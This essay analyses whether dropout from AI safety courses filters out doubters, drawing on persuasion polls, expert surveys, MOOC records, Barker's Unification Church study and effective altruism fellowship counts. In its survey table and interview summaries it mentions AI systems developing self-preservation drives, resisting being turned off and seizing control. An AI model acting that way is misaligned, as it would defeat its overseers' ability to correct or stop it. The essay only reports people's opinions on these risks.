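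Counterarguments made a large difference to people's estimates. In the first poll, the researchers listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Estimates rose overall in later rounds, when the researchers removed the objections. The rounds differed in other ways and the first was small, but a course that presents both sides would probably convert fewer people than one that doesn't.

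The largest recent experiments tested a different worry, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found no such distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, according to the University of Zurich, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI catastrophe, present-day harms or the benefits of AI. The warnings of catastrophe made people more afraid of such scenarios, but they remained much more worried about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation. Someone can therefore become more worried about catastrophic risk and still think that a course about it has the wrong priorities.

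The wording of a question can affect people's answers more than any of these arguments. In a public survey alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute got estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, than when it asked for percentages. The examples shown with the questions may have contributed to the gap. Researchers comparing the beliefs of leavers and finishers would at least need to ask both groups in the same way.

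### Surveys in university courses

Students taking a course for credit have a stronger reason to stay than volunteers do, so surveys at the start and end of such a course could show how doubters respond to the full case for AI risk. Recent courses have mostly measured other outcomes. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes surveys in weeks 1 and 13 that asked students how confident they felt about various skills. The study had no comparison group, and its surveys did not cover beliefs about catastrophe.

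*SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025) comes closer, because the researchers interviewed students before and after they worked with AI. Several were pessimistic at first about its effect on their field. By the end, some expected people to reject AI or thought human work was safer than they had feared, and one said that understanding AI had made it less frightening. These students were worried about jobs, but their answers suggest that learning more about AI can also reduce fear. Anders's 2011 experiment still seems to be the closest to a test of the catastrophe argument on students who had not chosen to hear it.

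### How uniform the field is

People who work on AI safety largely agree that AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing one is worth their time. Their views differ on how likely a catastrophe is, how it would happen and what to do about it.

Field's survey allows a rough comparison with other AI experts. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
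|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

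The safety researchers were much more inclined than the others to think the danger is serious, but only slightly more inclined to think that AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, which is central to the usual argument. The safety researchers' averages are all exact sevenths, so the group probably had only seven people.

Estimates of existential risk from AI vary widely within the field. Comments on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* include some results of a 2021 survey in which 27 people named their employer. On one of its two questions about existential risk, the median answer was 80 percent among the five from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 10 percent among the other 22. Even a person who says 10 percent could reasonably devote a career to the problem, and an end-of-course survey would probably count both that person and someone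 who says 80 percent as concerned.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports similar disagreement in interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Two of those 11 picked at random would disagree about half the time. Some thought AI would go from useful to overwhelming within a month, while others thought it would take up to a couple of years.

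Seven of the 17 accepted some version of the scenario in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and two rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or a collapse of trust in institutions. Seven wanted regulation and two were unenthusiastic about it. Three favoured slowing AI development, while another thought proposals for a pause were a panicked response to baseless fears.

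The interviewer looked for people with a range of opinions, so these numbers probably exaggerate disagreement in the field. But nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part, so the sample left out some of the most worried people. Everyone interviewed at least partly accepted that AI is an existential risk. Few people choose to work on a danger they don't believe in, so the interviewees would probably have agreed on this even if no doubter had ever dropped out of a course.

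Several of the experts thought the field was too insular and had too little independent thought. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes this criticism at length. AI safety researchers often train in programmes paid for by the same few donors, publish on their own forums and live near one another in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Many are also close friends or partners. The publication argues that ideas get too little scrutiny as a result, and that a few of them can come to dominate. (Its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of those donors.)

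One of its examples is the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which is research into the inner workings of AI models. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, has called this research misguided and blamed the enthusiasm on the influence of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. It was the most popular research direction in the FAR.AI interviews, with six people in favour and two against. The field does have critics of its own fashions, but most of them already accept that the problem is worth solving.

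People in a small social circle can argue energetically about how to prevent a catastrophe and seldom hear from anyone who thinks one is very unlikely. Nora Belrose, one of the less conventional experts in the interviews, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 percent and worried more about permanent inequality. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, after eight weeks of discussion, gave only about an eighth of that probability to an existential catastrophe of any kind from AI by 2100.

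## Dropout from other courses and from religious and social movements

People abandon free online courses in large numbers even when nobody disputes what the courses teach. The records of those courses give some idea of how much dropout to expect when people don't leave because of their beliefs. Unlike those records, a few studies of religious and social movements count everyone who heard a demanding message, including those who did not accept it.

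### Free online courses

The largest records come from massive open online courses (MOOCs), which universities put online for anyone to take. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) analysed six years of courses that Harvard and MIT ran on the edX platform. Their data covered 565 runs of 261 courses and nearly 13 million registrations, according to Times Higher Education's *Online university courses for the masses fail to materialise*, and more than half of the people who registered for a course never opened it. In 2017–18, about 3 percent of participants finished, compared with 46 percent of those who had paid for a verified certificate. Completion rates had fallen over the period, according to EdSurge's *Article in Journal Science Argues MOOC Participation Is Declining As Providers Pivot* (2019).

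AI safety courses keep far more of their participants than MOOCs do. But registering for a MOOC takes a minute and requires no commitment, whereas most AI safety courses require an application and place people in a group that expects them every week. The German winter course is more comparable because it admitted nearly everyone. About 47 percent of its applicants never attended, and 48 percent of those who came at least once completed it, a rate similar to that of MOOC students who had paid. The standards for completion differ, so the similarity is partly coincidence. Still, a course on any subject could have lost that many people.

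Small discussion groups on uncontroversial subjects would be a fairer comparison, but few organisers of free groups publish their figures. EdSurge's *For Best Results, Pair MOOCs With In-Person Support* (2019) describes a participant, Mazariegos, who liked feeling part of a worldwide group of people trying to grow their businesses. She had also decided beforehand that the course was relevant to her, so it is hard to say whether the group or her motivation kept her in the course.

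MOOC students tend to leave early. The educational technology blog e-Literate documented a rapid loss of students in the first two or three weeks. If people leave an AI safety course after the opening readings, the organiser therefore has little reason to blame the readings.

Helping students plan doesn't seem to solve the problem of dropout. Harvard Gazette's *In intervention study, MOOCs don't make the grade* (2020) describes an experiment with a quarter of a million students in about 250 online courses. Researchers added short exercises to the pre-course surveys, such as questions that helped students plan their study. They expected medium to large improvements but didn't find them.

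Students' intentions at the start matter more. In a 2014 study of nine Harvard online courses, Justin Reich found that 22 percent of students who said they meant to finish earned a certificate, compared with 6 percent of those who meant only to browse.

Unconvinced entrants could drop out of an AI safety course at a higher rate than concerned ones because fewer of them intended to finish, even if nobody rejected an argument. Suppose 80 percent of concerned entrants and 40 percent of unconvinced ones intend to finish, and belief affects completion in no other way. At Reich's rates, 19 percent of the concerned and 12 percent of the unconvinced would complete the course. Concerned entrants would be about 1.5 times as likely to finish, so a group split evenly at the start would produce finishers who are 60 percent concerned.

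### What an ordinary dropout rate can hide

A completion rate doesn't show who left, so doubters might be dropping out of AI safety courses more often than other participants even if these courses lose as many people as comparable courses on other subjects. A programming course might lose 40 of its 100 students to exams, illness and new jobs. If an AI safety course also lost 40, they might be mostly doubters, because concern about AI could motivate the others to continue when they're busy.

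A higher dropout rate than in other courses would be just as hard to interpret, because the readings might be longer or the participants might have more demanding jobs. To tell whether people with certain beliefs are more likely to leave, organisers need to know what participants believed at the start and which of them left. They can't learn this by comparing dropout rates between courses.

### The Unification Church workshops

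The sociologist Eileen Barker had such a count for residential workshops run by the Unification Church, a religious movement founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon. In the 1970s many parents and journalists believed that the church brainwashed the young people who joined it. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), Barker recalls testing this by following more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend workshops in the London area in 1979.

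The workshops had little in common with an AI safety course. Guests spent a weekend isolated from the outside world and had few chances to talk to one another without a member present. Joining usually meant giving up a career to raise money and recruit on the streets. Barker's study is still useful here because she counted the people who declined to join.

She reasoned that if the environment alone decided the outcome, everyone who attended should have joined. About 90 percent did not, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), 4 percent of the guests were full-time members two years afterwards. Out of every 1,000 guests, then, about 100 joined for more than a week and 40 remained. An interviewer who met only those 40 might think the workshop almost irresistible, because it had won over everyone they met.

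Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, followed 104 potential recruits in the United States at around the same time and got very similar results, according to Barker. Finding the same pattern in two countries makes it less likely that Barker's results were due to an unpersuasive group of recruiters in London.

Barker compared people who joined the movement with people who attended a workshop but did not join, and compared both groups with people of similar age and background who had nothing to do with the movement. Her samples included 224 British members and 217 workshop guests, according to British Religion in Numbers, an online catalogue of surveys. The converts were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and were not unusually weak or suggestible. Many were already looking for a religious answer to the world's problems, but Barker did not conclude that they had persuaded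 themselves. She writes in *In God's Name* that the workshop may have been necessary for conversion but was not sufficient. In a footnote, she withdraws the claim that it may have been necessary, because she had met a few members who joined after reading the movement's scripture by themselves.

Her account therefore includes both self-selection and persuasion. The workshop could persuade only people who already wanted something it offered. Part of the attraction was intellectual. Barker (2018) argues in *The Unification Church* that the religious teaching itself, which observers often overlooked, drew a considerable number of recruits.

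The test rules out only the extreme version of the brainwashing theory. A weekend workshop that persuaded one guest in ten to abandon a career could still be very powerful if none of those guests would have done so otherwise. Opponents of the movement argued roughly this. They thought it remarkable that almost 4 percent of guests were still members two years later, since only about 1 percent of people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies answered the call to come forward, and they then went home to their jobs. To measure the workshop's effect, Barker would have needed to turn away some willing guests at random and see how many joined anyway.

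Joining is also a much stricter standard than believing. Some of the 90 percent may have found the teaching plausible but not wanted to sell flowers in the street, just as a course can convince someone about AI without changing their career. Barker's count of recruits may therefore understate how many people the workshop influenced.

In *Religious Movements*, a review of the research, Barker (1986) reports that supporters of the brainwashing theory relied mainly on former members, especially those whom deprogrammers had extracted. People who had left by themselves were considerably less critical of the movement, so a researcher who heard from only one of these groups would have got a misleading picture of leavers in general. Barker also notes that people's accounts of joining and leaving become more selective over time, which is a reason for course organisers to contact leavers within weeks.

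Miscounting can also make a movement look more persuasive. Barker explains that people were more likely to count converts than defectors, partly because the movement wanted to look successful and its opponents wanted it to look dangerous. When she said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, listeners protested, and the chair of one campaign group said he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both claims could have been true, because so many of those who joined had left. Similarly, BlueDot's running total of people trained doesn't show how many are still interested.

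### Separating selection from teaching

Barker could show that joiners differed from other guests, but not how much the workshop changed the guests' views. Research on economics students comes closer to separating the effect of who enrolls from the effect of what they are taught. These students tend to give less to good causes than others do, either because less generous people choose economics or because the courses teach them to think about self-interest.

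Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose tested both explanations in *Selection or Indoctrination* (2011), using records from the University of Washington, where students could donate to two social programmes when they registered for classes. The records showed when each student donated and which economics courses they had taken. Economics majors gave less than other students, but taking the courses did not reduce their giving further, which suggests selection. Non-majors became less likely to give after taking economics courses, which suggests that the teaching affected them.

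The courses seem to have changed the students who were less drawn to the subject, while the majors already behaved as expected. If AI safety courses work similarly, a course that admits mostly committed people may persuade few of them. A more open course may persuade more people, but it would also have more doubters who could drop out. In the Harvard audience in March 2026, newcomers likewise moved towards concern more often than self-described experts.

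Unlike course surveys, the donation records did not depend on students remembering their earlier attitudes, and they included students who took one economics class and never came back, as long as they remained at the university. But donations are an imperfect measure of attitudes, because a student who stops giving may have become more selfish or may have come to doubt that the programme does any good. University students also have grades and degrees to keep them in a class they dislike, so the study is weak evidence about who would leave a voluntary course.

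### Effective altruism fellowships

The introductory fellowships of student effective altruism groups, which last about eight weeks, are the nearest relatives of AI safety courses. The London group of EA Northeastern, a student organisation at Northeastern University, has published its counts by term:

| Term | Started | Finished | Still engaged three months later | Still engaged six months later |
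|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 10 | 8 (80%) | 2 | 2 |
| Autumn 2023 | 43 | 29 (67%) | 12 | 5 |
| Spring 2024 | 25 | 17 (68%) | 4 | 2 |
| Autumn 2024 | 39 | 34 (87%) | Not given | Not given |
| Spring 2025 | 20 | 19 (95%) | Not given | Not given |

The share of starters who finished rose from 69 percent in the first three terms to 90 percent in the last two. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The arguments hardly changed, because the organisers kept most of the old syllabus. In autumn 2024 they added a project, made the discussion groups larger, advertised the fellowship as a serious commitment and required everyone to attend a final event. They also made a point of getting to know every participant through pub nights, dinners and study sessions.

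The organisers weren't sure which change had helped. The project may have suited career-minded students. One such student had dropped out that autumn, complaining that the fellowship was too much like an ordinary reading group. At BlueDot, by contrast, attendance fell sharply when the projects began. Participants may be more likely to stay if they build up a project week by week than if they start it as a new task after the discussions have ended.

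Friendship probably kept some doubters in the group as well as believers. But the new advertising may have discouraged half-interested people from applying, and the organisers rejected five of the 44 applicants that autumn after rejecting none in the earlier terms. The completion rate could therefore have been higher because the participants were more committed from the start. The group published no figures on what its participants believed, so nobody can tell whether the beliefs of those who finished had become more or less alike.

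More people stopped engaging after these fellowships than dropped out during them. Of the 78 people who started in the first three terms, 24 dropped out before the end, and at least 45 of the 54 who finished were no longer engaged six months later. At most nine finishers, or 12 percent of those who started, were still engaged. An organiser at another university estimated that 2 to 10 percent of students who start an introductory fellowship engage with effective altruism afterwards, but gave no data.

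These later losses could shape a community more than dropout from the course does. Suppose 40 percent of entrants are concerned about AI, and concerned people are 1.25 times as likely as the unconvinced to finish. Concerned people would then make up only 45 percent of finishers. If concerned finishers are four times as likely as the others to stay involved, they would make up 77 percent of those who remain. A survey on the last day of the course would therefore represent the entrants fairly well, and much better than a survey of the group's regular members a year later.

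People also often drift away when no belief is at stake. According to Times Higher Education, the share of MOOC students who came back for a second year fell from 38 percent in the early days of edX to 7 percent in 2016–17. Most of the Northeastern finishers who stopped coming may simply have had other things to do.

Some committed people dislike the fellowship format. The organiser behind the 2 to 10 percent estimate reports that about two in ten of their closest friends in the movement said they would never have signed up for an introductory fellowship or finished one. Those friends became deeply involved by other routes, but if they had started a fellowship and quit, they would have looked like doubters. The same organiser ran a four-day retreat as an alternative and found that a guest who loses interest on the second day has to stay and be miserable. This would help a researcher, because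 the doubters would still be there to answer the closing survey.

People who have already joined the movement also drop out, but more slowly. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, found that about ten of the 69 people on the attendance list of a 2014 effective altruism retreat, or 14 percent, had left the movement within six years. Only one of the 24 speakers had left, compared with a fifth of everyone else. A rougher estimate, based on the movement's surveys, is a loss of 40 percent in four years. About 1,500 people answered the 2014 survey, but only 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined by 2014. This method counts everyone who skipped the later survey as having left. The surveys also covered many people who were less involved than the retreat guests.

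Todd expects people with friends or colleagues in the movement to be the least likely to leave, and deliberately does not judge whether those who left had good reasons. The speakers may have stayed because they were more convinced than other guests, or because most of them ended up working for the movement's organisations. Someone whose job and friends are all in the movement has reasons to stay even after they begin to doubt its ideas, and Todd would still count them as involved.
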